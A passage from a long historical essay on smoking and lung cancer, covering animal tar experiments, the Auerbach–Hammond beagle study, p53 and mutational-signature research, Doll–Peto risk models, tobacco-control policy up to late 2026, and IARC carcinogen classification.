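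Hill's remark about the 8.30 supports a similar answer. He was criticising people who delay because they might be wrong, but the remark applies equally to people who want drastic action because something terrible might happen. Douglas likewise thinks the chance of being struck by a meteorite is too small to consider. That is sensible for one person on an ordinary day, but less so for a government considering a meteorite that could kill millions. The formula gives weight to any probability above zero, so it does not justify the demand for evidence. A better reason to demand evidence is that nobody can estimate tiny probabilities by imagination alone. One person may guess one in a billion and another one in a trillion, and their estimates of the expected loss then differ by a factor of a thousand.

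People can also imagine catastrophes that a precaution might cause. Banning an antibiotic, for example, might let a new disease spread from farm animals to people. If there is no evidence for that danger or for the one the ban is meant to prevent, there is no reason to give either more weight. A cheap precaution such as a research project may still be reasonable. But people can imagine endless dangers, and a government that spent £1 million on each would soon run out of money, so it has to rank them by the evidence.

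The objection is much stronger against *minimax*, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, without considering how probable each outcome is. Jeffrey thought this extremely pessimistic, because it means treating nature as an opponent that knows what people fear and tries to bring it about. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes right, but said nobody had explained when.

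## Animal experiments and the discovery of how smoke causes cancer, 1953 to the 2020s

Hill did not require biological plausibility, and in 1965 the biology of smoking was still only partly understood. Tobacco tar caused skin cancer in mice, but smoke had rarely given animals lung cancer, and nobody knew what it did inside a cell.

### Roffo's rabbits

Roffo (1940), in *The Carcinogenic Effects of Tobacco*, summarised ten years of experiments at his cancer institute in Buenos Aires. He first passed tobacco smoke through cold water and painted the liquid inside the ears of ten rabbits every second day. One rabbit developed cancer after eight months, and seven others died of poisoning. He had more success with tar made by heating the tobacco itself. The liquid that came off at 100 °C had no effect, but the tar produced between 120 and 350 °C caused growths in about 98 per cent of the rabbits,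 some of which became cancerous. The percentage cannot be exact, since he had only 30 rabbits for three products. Roffo blamed the tar, not the nicotine, and in 1939 he reported that it contained benzopyrene, a hydrocarbon like those in coal tar.

According to Proctor's *Angel H Roffo*, the British cancer researcher Ernest Kennaway objected that Roffo had burned his tobacco at too high a temperature. His objection was weak, because cigarettes in a smoking machine later reached 850 to 890 °C. The tobacco companies complained that Roffo had distilled the tobacco instead of smoking it, although they used the same method themselves. Their complaint was fairer, because a smoker draws air through a burning cigarette, and this may produce different substances from those produced by distillation.

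### Tar on the backs of mice

Wynder and Graham, whose hospital study had appeared in 1950, avoided this problem by building a machine that smoked cigarettes. With their assistant Adele Croninger, they mixed the tar with acetone and painted it on the backs of mice three times a week. Washington University's *The Great American Smokeout* reports that of 81 mice, 59 per cent developed papillomas, which are benign growths, and 44.4 per cent developed skin cancer. Two weeks before the cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in December 1953, Graham told *Time* that the experiments had proved "beyond any doubt" that something in cigarette smoke can produce cancer.

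The experiment answered one of Fisher's objections. Mice do not choose whether to smoke, so a gene that made people like cigarettes could not explain the tumours in the mice. But the experiment showed only that condensed tar could cause cancer on the skin of mice, whereas smokers breathe fresh smoke into their lungs.

The doses were also very high. In *Experimental Production of Cancer with Cigarette Tar* (1956), a follow-up using several strains of mice, Wynder, Lupberger and Grener applied an average of 65 milligrams of tar at each painting. Three paintings a week come to about 10 grams a year, a third of the weight of a 30-gram mouse. A 75-kilogram man who smokes 20 cigarettes a day, each with 35 milligrams of tar, takes in about 255 grams a year, or a third of one per cent of his weight. The mice therefore got roughly 100 times as much tar relative to body weight. Body weight is a crude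 basis for comparing doses to skin and lungs, but nobody could work out a smoker's risk from the share of mice that developed cancer.

At first, other laboratories had mixed results. *Biological Tests for Carcinogenic Action of Tar from Cigarette Smoke* (Hamer and Woodhouse, 1956) found no cancer-causing effect in a small series of tests with British cigarettes, and pointed out that all the positive evidence came from one group in one country. Another British researcher, Passey, did see tumours, but they were hard to interpret because his mice also developed skin ulcers whether or not he painted them. *Incomplete Carcinogens in Cigarette Smoke Condensate* (Roe, Salaman and Cohen, 1959) reported that three more groups had confirmed Wynder's result by the end of 1959. The British tobacco industry's own laboratory in Harrogate came to agree. Its paper *Carcinogenic action of cigarette smoke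 condensate on mouse skin* (Day, 1967) said that the condensate "undoubtedly" caused cancer in the surface tissues of laboratory animals.

Wynder and Hoffmann defended skin tests in *The Epidermis and the Respiratory Tract as Bioassay Systems in Tobacco Carcinogenesis*. They argued that the lining of the airways has to become squamous, like skin, before it turns malignant, and that surface cells probably respond to carcinogens in much the same way wherever they are. Skin tests were also cheap enough to use for comparing many tobacco products. These are good reasons to use mouse skin to identify dangerous substances, but skin tests did not replace tests on lungs.

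### Why smoke rarely gave animals lung cancer

Even putting tar directly into animals' lungs seldom produced tumours. *The Production of Lung Tumours in Rats* describes ten rats that received tar from a smoking machine and developed no tumours. Two of eight other rats developed tumours after receiving a mixture of killed tuberculosis bacteria and an extract from used cigarette filters.

Most inhalation experiments used chambers in which animals breathed smoke passively, as the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (1971) explains. Some mice developed more of the lung tumours their strain was already prone to, but no clear cases of squamous cell carcinoma, the type most closely linked to smoking in people. Critics emphasised these failures. SourceWatch's *Smoking beagles* quotes a writer in a 1957 medical journal who thought that fifty years of failed attempts cast "serious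 doubt on the validity of the cigarette-lung cancer theory".

A failed experiment is evidence against a theory only if it would probably have succeeded if the theory were true, and there was good reason to doubt that here. Smoke is so poisonous that many small animals died before a cancer had time to grow. Around 1970 the researcher Dontenwill found a way to keep hamsters alive through long exposure, and used radioactive tracers to see where the smoke particles settled. Per unit of area, the larynx received at least 187 times as much smoke material as the lungs. The worst damage was also in the larynx, where one hamster developed an early invasive cancer. Mice of the A/J strain eventually developed lung tumours after breathing smoke for up to 18 months, according to *Toxicological Assessment of Flavor Ingredients in E-Vapor Products*, but this strain gets lung tumours very easily.

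### Auerbach's autopsies

Oscar Auerbach, a pathologist at a veterans' hospital in New Jersey, looked for early damage in people. In one study, he and his colleagues examined the airways of 72 dead men and women who had smoked for at least ten years and then stopped for at least five. They matched each one by age, occupation and residence with a current smoker and with someone who had never smoked, and studied about 50 thin sections of tissue from each person. They found abnormal cells in places that had lost their *cilia*, the tiny hairs that sweep dirt out of the lungs, in 19.0 per cent of sections from current smokers, 0.9 per cent from ex-smokers and 0.1 per cent from those who had never smoked.

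In another study, of 339 people who had died without lung cancer, such damage increased with the amount smoked. This suggested that cancer was the last stage of a long process that also occurred in smokers who never became ill. But an autopsy shows each airway at only one moment, so Auerbach could not tell which abnormal cells would have become cancers. Spain and colleagues found less damage when they examined men who had died suddenly. They saw metaplasia, a milder change, in half of the non-smokers and about three-quarters of the heavier smokers, but no precancerous cells in anyone.

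### The smoking beagles

On 6 February 1970 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that 12 of 86 dogs taught to smoke had developed lung cancer, as Mother Jones recalls. Auerbach and Cuyler Hammond had cut an opening in the windpipe of each beagle and trained it to draw in smoke through a tube. The experiment lasted 875 days. These are the results for the control dogs and three of the four smoking groups:

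| Group | Cigarettes per dog | Tar per dog (grams) | Dogs | Dogs with lung tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Filter cigarettes | 6,143 | 109 | 12 | 4 |
| Half as many, without filter | 3,103 | 104 | 12 | 7 |
| Full number, without filter | 6,129 | 208 | 24 | 19 |

The fourth group, 38 heavier dogs, also smoked the full number of cigarettes without a filter. Most were still alive and smoking when Auerbach and Hammond reported their results.

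If smoking had no effect, a difference at least as large as that between 19 of 24 dogs and 2 of 8 would occur by chance about once in a hundred times. All 12 dogs with invasive tumours had smoked the full number of unfiltered cigarettes, and the controls had only non-invasive tumours. Two of the heavily exposed dogs had early squamous cell carcinomas that looked just like those of human smokers, though most of the other tumours were of a kind less common in people. The study was too small to show much about filters. The filter group and the half-dose group took in almost the same amount of tar, and the difference between 4 and 7 dogs could easily be due to chance.

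The Tobacco Institute replied that nobody could draw conclusions from dogs under such stressful conditions. But the controls had the same operation, and none of them died during the experiment, whereas 28 of the smoking dogs did. The research manager of the British company Gallaher took the study more seriously in a confidential memo of April 1970, which Frontline's *Auerbach Dog Study* reproduces. He noted that the smoke bypassed the mouth, which traps some of its constituents, and that the dogs had received a massive dose. Adjusted for body weight, the largest dose was equivalent to about 42 cigarettes a day for a man, which some heavy smokers reach. He still concluded that the work proved "beyond reasonable doubt" that fresh smoke causes cancer in dogs' lungs, and that it very probably does so in people's. He also wrote that the controls showed no sign of cancerous changes, apparently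 overlooking the two with tumours.

Long after that, the president of Philip Morris argued in testimony that nobody had proved that smoking causes cancer, because researchers had not been able to reproduce it in animals. The *New York Times* quoted the testimony in 1993.

### From smoke to mutation

By 1971 chemists had found many carcinogens in smoke, but only in tiny amounts. One cigarette yielded about 39 nanograms of benzo[a]pyrene, the best-known of the hydrocarbons, which seemed far too little to explain the tumours that tar caused in mice. Part of the explanation was that smoke contains both *initiators*, which make a lasting change in a cell, and *promoters*, which make changed cells multiply. Roe and his colleagues had found that phenols from smoke acted as promoters on mouse skin. Other substances in smoke paralyse the cilia, so carcinogens stay in the airways longer.

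Benzo[a]pyrene is harmless to DNA until the body processes it. *Cellular Senescence Triggered by Food and Environmental Genotoxins* describes how enzymes turn it into BPDE, a highly reactive substance that attaches to DNA. BPDE attaches most readily to guanine (G), one of the four letters of the genetic code. DNA Learning Center's *Smoking gun* explains that if the cell does not repair the damage before it divides, it may misread the G as a T when copying its DNA, and the daughter cells inherit the error.

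Most such errors do no harm, but some fall in genes that control growth. One of these genes is p53, which helps to stop damaged cells from multiplying. About half of all lung tumours have a p53 mutation, and G-to-T changes in the gene are more common in lung tumours than in most other cancers. Denissenko, Pao and colleagues (1996), in *Preferential formation of benzo[a]pyrene adducts at lung cancer mutational hotspots in P53*, treated human cells, including cells from the airways, with BPDE and mapped where it attached to the gene. BPDE bound most strongly at codons 157, 248 and 273, which are also the main places where lung tumours carry p53 mutations.

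Denissenko and colleagues concluded that the chemical determined where the mutations arose. The rival explanation was selection. Mutations might arise all over the gene from many causes, but tumours would show those at certain positions because only those help a cell outgrow its neighbours. *Tobacco smoke carcinogens, DNA damage and p53 mutations in smoking-associated cancers* supports direct damage, but adds that several other smoke carcinogens also cause G-to-T changes. The evidence therefore points to smoke more firmly than to benzo[a]pyrene alone. The two explanations are also compatible, since a chemical could determine where mutations arise and selection which of them survive. As late as 2015, *Base damage, local sequence context and TP53 mutation hotspots* described the cause of the pattern as "extensively debated".

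This dispute was about how smoke causes cancer, not whether it does. The Surgeon General's committee had named cigarettes as a cause of lung cancer 32 years earlier, without knowing about BPDE or p53, although the mouse and autopsy results had made its conclusion more plausible. Cigarette companies had meanwhile continued to argue successfully in court that a statistical correlation is not proof (BioWorld, 1996). Waiting for the mechanism would have delayed the committee's conclusion by three decades without changing it.

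### Counting mutations

In December 2009 researchers described the first complete genome of a small-cell lung cancer. They compared a patient's tumour with the same patient's normal blood cells and found about 23,000 mutations, most of the kind that tobacco causes. The Sanger Institute's *One mutation every day* (2009) estimates one mutation for every 15 cigarettes, which implies about 345,000 cigarettes, or 20 a day for 47 years.

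Alexandrov, Ju and colleagues (2016), in *Mutational signatures associated with tobacco smoking in human cancer*, studied 5,243 cancers of types that smoking makes more common. They looked for *mutational signatures*, characteristic patterns of DNA changes that particular causes leave behind, and compared smokers with people who had never smoked. According to Sanger Institute's *Smoking a pack a day for a year causes 150 mutations*, they estimated that a pack a day for a year adds these numbers of mutations to each cell:

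| Organ | Extra mutations per cell per year |
|---|---|
| Lung | 150 |
| Larynx | 97 |
| Pharynx | 39 |
| Mouth | 23 |
| Bladder | 18 |
| Liver | 6 |

The lung estimate works out at one mutation for every 49 cigarettes, a third of the earlier rate. The later figure is probably better because it averages the excess mutations in smokers, whereas the earlier one counted all the mutations in a single tumour.

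The main smoking signature appears mostly in tissues that smoke touches directly, and researchers can reproduce it by treating cells with benzo[a]pyrene. *Topography of mutational signatures in non-small cell lung cancer* reports that it also appears in 6 per cent of non-smokers, perhaps because they breathed other people's smoke or their smoking histories were wrong. Most of these mutations play no part in the cancer, so the signature alone proves only that smoke damaged the cells. The p53 findings show that some of the damage falls in a gene that protects against tumours. The inherited constitution Fisher proposed would not by itself explain why smokers' tumours contain damage from smoke.

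Studies disagree on whether tumours have more mutations the more a patient has smoked. *Comprehensive Genomic Profiling in Advanced Non‐Small Cell Lung Cancer* found a correlation of 0.56 between the two in about 95 Finnish patients. *Deep multi-region whole-genome sequencing reveals heterogeneity and gene-by-environment interactions* found no such correlation in 576 tumours, but that analysis left out tumours with two kinds of mutation that are common in non-smokers, so it may have compared mainly smokers with one another. It also suggested that inherited differences in DNA repair make some smokers gain many more mutations than others from the same number of cigarettes.

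### What the mechanism explained

The genome studies helped explain how smoking causes cancer in organs that smoke never reaches. One is the bladder, where the 1964 committee had not decided whether smoking caused cancer. In these organs, smoking seems to speed up mutation processes that already go on in every cell. Smoke may also cause cancer through the body's own APOBEC enzymes, which alter DNA. *Tobacco smoke carcinogens exacerbate APOBEC mutagenesis and carcinogenesis*, a 2025 study, found nearly twice as many APOBEC-type mutations in smokers' lung cancers as in non-smokers'.

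Identifying the harmful constituents of smoke has been harder. Roffo was right that tar matters more than nicotine, and *Involvement of p53 Mutation and Mismatch Repair Proteins Dysregulation* calls NNK, a substance specific to tobacco, the most potent carcinogen in smoke. But in 2023 *Dissection of Cancer Mutational Signatures with Individual Components of Cigarette Smoking* described the matching of constituents to mutations as incomplete. Filters removed some of the tar but did not make cigarettes safe. In one early study, heavy smokers who switched to filters still had five times the lung cancer mortality of non-smokers.

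Researchers can now better explain why quitting helps. In 2009 researchers at the Sanger Institute suspected that stem cells without mutations gradually replace the damaged ones after a smoker quits. *Commonalities and differences in the mutational signature and somatic driver mutation landscape* describes how Yoshida and colleagues later sequenced single cells from people's airways. Current smokers' cells averaged about 5,300 mutations and ex-smokers' about 2,330. Among people who had ever smoked, the cells fell into two groups, one heavily mutated and the other with no more mutations than the cells of people who had never smoked. This fits the idea of gradual replacement and Auerbach's finding that ex-smokers had few abnormal cells, but researchers have not observed the replacement happening in the same person.

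Mutations do not fully explain who gets cancer. *Context-dependent selection sculpts mutational landscapes in the normal lung*, published in July 2026, confirms that smoking and age both add mutations to lung tissue that looks healthy. *From chronic airway injury to lung cancer*, a review from November 2026, notes that healthy people carry many cells with mutations in cancer genes, including p53, and that most of these cells never become tumours. Researchers still cannot tell which of a smoker's damaged cells will become cancerous.

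## Late deaths and slow tobacco control, 1954 to 2026

Lung cancer usually appears several decades after a person starts to smoke, so death statistics showed the harm from cigarettes very late. Governments then took decades more to discourage smoking, although they could have acted sooner. Even if Britain and the United States had banned cigarettes in 1954, lung cancer deaths from earlier smoking would have continued for many years.

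### From cigarettes to deaths

Americans smoked the most cigarettes per adult in 1963. Their lung cancer death rate peaked 27 years later for men, in 1990, and 34 years later for women, in 1997, based on the peak years in *Temporal Trends in Lung Cancer Mortality Across 48 Countries*. The women's peak came later partly because women had taken up cigarettes later than men. In Britain, 65 per cent of men smoked in 1948, according to *Twenty-year sociodemographic trends in lung cancer in non-smokers*, and the share fell after that. The lung cancer death rate among men in England and Wales peaked about 27 years later, in 1975.

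Comparisons between countries show a similar lag. *Recent epidemiological studies of lung cancer mortality cigarette smoking and air pollution* compared men's death rates in 1958–59 with each country's earlier cigarette consumption. The correlation with consumption 6 and 11 years before was only 0.3 to 0.4 at most ages, but the correlation with consumption 16 and 21 years before averaged 0.53 to 0.75, depending on age.

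The early studies also underestimated the eventual risk of smoking. *Smoking, smoking cessation, and lung cancer in the UK since 1950* (2000) estimated that a British man who smoked had a 6 per cent chance of dying of lung cancer by the age of 75 at 1950 death rates, and a 16 per cent chance at 1990 rates, if nothing else killed him first. For women who smoked, the chance rose from 1 to 10 per cent. The risk rose because older smokers in 1990 were more likely to have smoked cigarettes all their adult lives, not because cigarettes had become deadlier. Many older smokers in 1950 had started late or switched from pipes.

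Doll and Hill's study of doctors had run for forty years before it became clear that smoking would eventually kill about half of all persistent smokers. The full effect took even longer to appear in British women. Women born around 1940 were the first generation in which many smoked heavily throughout adult life, so researchers could not measure the result directly until this century (Chadwick, 2012, *The 21st century hazards of smoking and benefits of stopping*).

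### Why the years matter more than the dose

Richard Doll and Richard Peto worked out how risk grows with time from twenty years of data on the doctors. In *Cigarette smoking and bronchial carcinoma* (1978), they found that among men who had started between the ages of 16 and 25, the yearly rate of lung cancer between 40 and 79 was

0.273 × 10⁻¹² × (cigarettes a day + 6)² × (age − 22.5)^4.5

For a man smoking 20 cigarettes a day, the formula gives about 22 cases per 100,000 a year at age 45 and about 650 at age 70. They were less sure about the part of the formula for the number of cigarettes, because men made errors in reporting their smoking and because there were other biases.

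Julian Peto (2012), in *That the effects of smoking should be measured in pack-years*, uses a simpler version, in which the extra risk is proportional to the number of cigarettes a day and to the fourth power of the years smoked. Someone who has smoked a pack a day for 15 years has an extra risk of 3.7 per 100,000 a year, which rises to 300 per 100,000 after 45 years. Tripling the years therefore multiplies the extra risk by 3⁴, or 81. A power of 4.5 would multiply it by 140, so "about a hundredfold" is a fair summary. Smoking three packs a day instead of one would only triple the extra risk.

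The rise is probably steep because a cell has to go through several changes before it becomes cancerous. Suppose it needs five, each with a small, constant chance of happening every year. The chance that a given change has happened grows in proportion to the number of years, so the chance that four have happened grows with the fourth power of that number. The fifth can then happen at any time. Real cancers are less regular, and smoking probably speeds up only some of the changes.

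This pattern makes smoking look safe in its early years. The middle column of this table is the sum of the yearly risks in Julian Peto's model for 100,000 people who start smoking a pack a day at 15, ignoring deaths from other causes. The last column assumes that they all stop at the age shown and that their yearly risk then stays constant, as it roughly does in people who quit.

| Age | Extra lung cancers so far | Extra lung cancers by 75 if everyone stops at this age |
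|---|---|---|
| 35 | 50 | 500 |
| 45 | 360 | 2,100 |
| 55 | 1,500 | 5,200 |
| 65 | 4,600 | 9,100 |
| 75 | 11,400 | 11,400 |

By age 35, after twenty years of smoking, fewer than one in 200 of smokers' eventual lung cancers have appeared. A government that got them all to stop then would prevent nearly all the rest. If it waited until they were 55, only 13 per cent of the cancers would have appeared, but the number already diagnosed or no longer avoidable would be about ten times as high as if everyone had stopped at 35. More teenagers would also have started smoking in each year of the delay.

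*Influence of dose and duration of smoking on lung cancer rates* (1986) makes the same point about whole countries, where lung cancer rates can stay "very misleadingly low" for a few decades after smoking becomes common. But the relative risk need not be low. In Julian Peto's model, a 30-year-old smoker already has more than five times a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer. A very large study could therefore detect the hazard early, although 10,000 young smokers would have only about five extra cancers in their first twenty years of smoking.

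### What quitting prevents

When people stop smoking, their yearly risk of lung cancer stays roughly constant for more than a decade instead of climbing. Julian Peto infers that smoking does not affect the last change a cell goes through before it becomes cancerous, because otherwise the risk would fall as soon as people quit. Quitting helps mainly by preventing the steep increase in risk later in life.

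The observed benefits are large. These figures are for British men. The lung cancer risks come from *Smoking, smoking cessation, and lung cancer in the UK since 1950*. The years of life come from the study of doctors, as Cancer Research UK reported in *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004).

| Age at quitting | Risk of lung cancer by 75 | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
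| Never quit | 16% | 0 |
| 60 | 10% | 3 |
| 50 | 6% | 6 |
| 40 | 3% | 9 |
| 30 | 2% | 10 |

People who quit may also drink less or exercise more, so tobacco may not account for the whole difference. But the American trial that randomly assigned smokers to a stopping programme also found fewer deaths, and other data support the lung cancer figures. *The cumulative risk of lung cancer among current, ex- and never-smokers* put the risk by age 75 in Britain, Germany and Italy at 14 to 16 per cent for men who still smoked, 4 to 6.5 per cent for ex-smokers and under 1 per cent for men who had never smoked.

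Some benefits of tobacco control come much faster. After the British smoke-free laws, hospital admissions fell by 5 per cent for asthma and 2.4 per cent for heart attacks. Lung cancer is unusually slow, so a government that judged its policy only by lung cancer deaths would think for years that the policy had failed.

### Warnings, advertising and taxes

In February 1954 Britain's health minister, Iain Macleod, told Parliament that smoking and lung cancer were related, but he proposed no restrictions. Doll recalled in Cancer World (2017) that the minister who announced the Medical Research Council's verdict in 1957 was smoking a cigarette as he spoke. Others tell this story about Macleod in 1954, and Doll may have confused the two occasions.

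The first laws came in 1965. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television that August. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission had wanted packs and advertisements to state that smoking could cause death from cancer. Under pressure from tobacco companies, Congress required only the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and only on packs. It also barred the commission for the next few years from requiring warnings in advertisements.

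From 1967, American broadcasters had to carry antismoking messages to balance the cigarette commercials. Consumption fell from about 4,280 cigarettes per adult in 1967 to about 3,990 in 1970. In January 1971 a ban ended the broadcast commercials, and most of the free antismoking messages disappeared with them. By 1973 consumption had risen to about 4,150. Other things changed in those years too, but the ban did not produce a quick fall in smoking, and the companies saved the money they had been spending on commercials.

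Taxes reduce smoking more reliably. In rich countries, a 10 per cent increase in price typically reduces cigarette consumption by about 4 per cent. Yet the American federal tax stayed at 8 cents a pack from 1951 until 1983, while inflation cut its real value by nearly three-quarters. Britain taxed cigarettes much more heavily, and from 1993 to 2000 its governments' policy was to raise the tax faster than inflation every year.

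### Lawsuits, a treaty and federal regulation

In November 1998 the largest American tobacco companies settled with 46 states, which had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop using billboards and cartoon characters, and to close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research. They raised prices to cover much of the cost, which discouraged smoking. But the states did not have to spend the money on prevention. *Amid federal anti-tobacco cuts, NYS gets 'F' for prevention programs* (Colangelo, 2026) reports that New York takes in more than $1 billion a year from the settlement and tobacco taxes, and that the American Lung Association faults it for spending too little of this on prevention.

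The federal government brought its own case under the racketeering law, which Congress had written for organised crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes, secondhand smoke and their marketing to teenagers. An appeals court had already ruled out making them give up past profits. Kessler ordered them to publish corrections, but their appeals delayed the first ones until November 2017.

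The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control came into force in 2005. Countries that join it agree to tax tobacco, restrict advertising, protect people from smoke and keep the industry out of health policy. Britain joined, but the United States signed the treaty without ratifying it. The US Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no authority to do so. Congress gave it that authority in 2009, though not the power to ban all cigarettes or to reduce their nicotine to zero.

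The table shows how many adults smoked around the time of each step. The British and American surveys use somewhat different definitions, and the older British figures cover only Great Britain.

| Year | United States | Adults who smoked | Britain | Adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–66 | Warning on packs | 42% | Ban on television advertising | About half |
| 1971 | Ban on broadcast advertising | 37% | Warning on packs, agreed with the companies | Almost half |
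| 1998 | Settlement with the states | 24% | Government white paper on smoking | 28% |
| 2006–07 | Racketeering judgment | 21% | Smoke-free workplaces and pubs | 21% |
| 2009 | Federal regulation | 21% | Law against shop displays | 21% |
| 2025 | | 9% | | 10% |

American smoking had fallen by more than two-fifths before the settlement, and it fell by more than half after 2009. No single law stands out as the cause. ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) credits a combination of taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, education campaigns and changing attitudes. These figures probably don't allow a more exact explanation.

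### The position in late 2026

The British Parliament has now gone further than any of these steps. From 1 January 2027, it will be illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they become (NHS guide, *What is the new law on tobacco*). The Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026, almost a thousand days after the government of the time first announced the plan. Nixon (2026), the head of Philip Morris International's British business, calls the Act a step forward in regulation in *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act*.

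About 4.9 million British adults still smoked in 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK*. Among people aged 18 to 24, the share had fallen from 25.7 per cent in 2011 to 7.2 per cent, so the ban speeds up a change that was already under way. *New year, new smokefree future*, by the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health, cites an estimate that the ban will prevent 154,800 deaths by 2100. That equals only two or three years of smoking deaths at the present rate. The number is low partly because smoking deaths come long after people start smoking, and the oldest people affected by the ban will not turn 75 until 2084.

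The ban does not cover vapes, which 9.9 per cent of people aged 16 and over in Great Britain use. The NHS considers vaping less harmful than smoking but does not know its long-term effects. Few people have vaped for more than twenty years, so if vapes caused lung cancer as slowly as cigarettes do, hardly any cases would have appeared yet. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that vapes are safe. The stronger evidence is that vapers inhale much less of the known carcinogens than smokers do.

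In the United States, smoking is at a record low, but the federal government has dismantled much of its tobacco control programme. The Office on Smoking and Health tracked smoking, supported telephone lines for people who wanted to quit and ran the "Tips from Former Smokers" advertisements. The Trump administration sent its staff layoff notices in April 2025. Congress still gave the office $246 million for 2026, but ABC News' *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026) reported in August that the office had no staff, though much of the grant money still reached states. By October the administration had again asked Congress to reorganise and cut the health agencies. Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*, expects Congress to refuse, as it did the year before.

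### Why control took so long

Honest doubt explains part of the delay before 1964. Doll told Cancer World that the discovery of bacteria still dominated medical thinking in the 1950s, and doctors who expected each disease to have its own germ found it hard to accept smoking as a cause when most smokers survived it. Doubt is a poor explanation for the delay after the Surgeon General's report. British and American officials had the same evidence but acted at different times, so their choices must have depended on something besides the science. Britain banned television advertising more than five years before the United States did, but it introduced pack warnings about five years later than the United States, and did so through a voluntary agreement with the companies instead of a law.

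The companies' actions explain much more of the later delay. In 1963 the chief lawyer of the American company Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe it was. Brown & Williamson stated the strategy in a 1969 document: "Doubt is our product". The companies also sold low-tar cigarettes to people who might otherwise have quit, although smokers often made up for the lower yield by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. The companies' lobbying and litigation had clear effects, including the weak warning of 1965, the loss of federal authority in 2000 and the eleven-year wait for the court's corrections.

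But smoking would not have ended quickly even without the companies' deception. About 83 per cent of British smokers start in their teens, and by the time they worry about cancer, many cannot easily stop. Addiction explains why smoking fell slowly after people knew the risk, but it explains less well why governments failed to keep teenagers from starting, except insofar as so many voters, doctors and ministers smoked themselves in the 1950s and 1960s.

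Tax revenue also mattered, because tobacco brought in roughly a seventh of the British government's income around 1950. A finance minister had good reason to fear a sudden collapse in smoking, but should have welcomed higher taxes. If a pack costs £10, including £8 of tax, another £1 of tax reduces sales by about 4 per cent and raises revenue by about 8 per cent. Revenue can therefore explain reluctance to ban cigarettes, but not why Congress left the federal tax unchanged for 32 years. The conflict of interest is worse in China, where the state owns the dominant cigarette company.

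Respect for choice is the most defensible reason for going slowly on tobacco control, but it is a far stronger argument against a ban than against warnings or advertising restrictions. It is also weaker where smoke harms other people, and smoke-free laws spread only after studies in the 1980s had linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer. The British generational ban is meant to respect the choices of existing smokers, but it treats two adults born a day apart, on either side of the cutoff, differently for the rest of their lives.

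Tobacco companies probably did the most to delay specific laws after 1964, while addiction did the most to slow the fall in smoking once the laws existed. Nobody can say precisely how many years each added, because they reinforced each other. Addicted smokers wanted reassurance, and the companies defended smoking as a free choice even though many of their customers wanted to quit.

### Deaths caused and averted

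Any estimate of these deaths depends on the comparison used. To count the deaths smoking caused, researchers compare the actual number with the number expected if smokers had died at the same rates as similar people who never smoked. On this basis, Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that smoking had caused 17.7 million deaths in the United States between 1964 and 2012. The Surgeon General's report of the same year gave a total of more than 20 million, partly because it included deaths among non-smokers from secondhand smoke. For Britain, Richard Peto estimated 6.3 million deaths from tobacco between 1950 and 2000, according to Cancer Research UK's *Study reveals tobacco’s 6.3 million death toll* (2005). At the peak in the 1960s, tobacco caused half of all deaths among middle-aged men.

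Holford and colleagues estimated that about 8 million more Americans would have died early by 2012 if people had continued to take up and give up smoking as they did before 1964. They attributed every change in smoking after 1964 to tobacco control, including changes due to news reports or a doctor's advice, though some people would probably have quit without any of these influences. The estimate also cannot show how many early deaths a particular law prevented.

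Moolgavkar and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the fall in smoking had prevented about 800,000 American lung cancer deaths between 1975 and 2000. If every smoker had quit in 1964 and nobody had started, the figure would have been about 2.5 million. No government could have achieved that, so the difference of about 1.7 million is an upper limit on how many more of these deaths faster political action could have prevented.

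*Temporal Trends in Lung Cancer Mortality Across 48 Countries* compares the deaths in each country after its death rate peaked with the number expected from the peak rate. It finds 821,904 fewer lung cancer deaths among American men by 2017 and 451,482 fewer among men in England and Wales by 2016. Among American women the figure is only 99,874, because their peak came later and their rate had fallen less. This method leaves out deaths that tobacco control prevented before the peak, when it may only have slowed the rise, and includes deaths that better treatment prevented. *Maintaining momentum* notes that American lung cancer mortality has fallen fastest in the past decade, after new drugs arrived.

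The number of deaths is still rising worldwide. Tobacco caused about 1.24 million lung cancer deaths in 2021, 63 per cent more than in 1990, according to *Tobacco-related lung cancer burden in the Western Pacific Region*. More than half were in the Western Pacific region, which includes China. The region's total had increased by 163 per cent since 1990. Larger and older populations account for some of this increase, and many of those who died had started smoking before 1980.

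## Hill's viewpoints in cancer agencies and courts, 1971 to 2026

Hill gave no rules for weighing his nine viewpoints and left that to his readers' judgment. Cancer agencies and American courts have needed such rules, because agencies have to publish a conclusion on each substance they review, and judges have to decide whether a jury may hear an expert who relies on the viewpoints.

### How agencies classify carcinogens

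The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, began evaluating possible carcinogens in 1971. It gives each review to a panel of independent scientists, who grade three kinds of evidence separately.

The panel calls the human evidence "sufficient" if there is an association and the members are reasonably confident that chance, bias and confounding do not explain it. They call it "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but they cannot rule out the alternatives. They judge this using considerations much like Hill's. Animal evidence is usually sufficient if the substance causes tumours in two species or in two independent experiments. Mechanistic evidence is strong if the substance behaves as known carcinogens do, for example by damaging DNA. Mechanistic evidence counts most when it comes from exposed people.

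Under the current rules of IARC (2019), the panel then combines the grades:

| Group | Meaning | Main ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient human evidence, or sufficient animal evidence plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of the following, at least one of them from people or human cells: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong mechanistic evidence |
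| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
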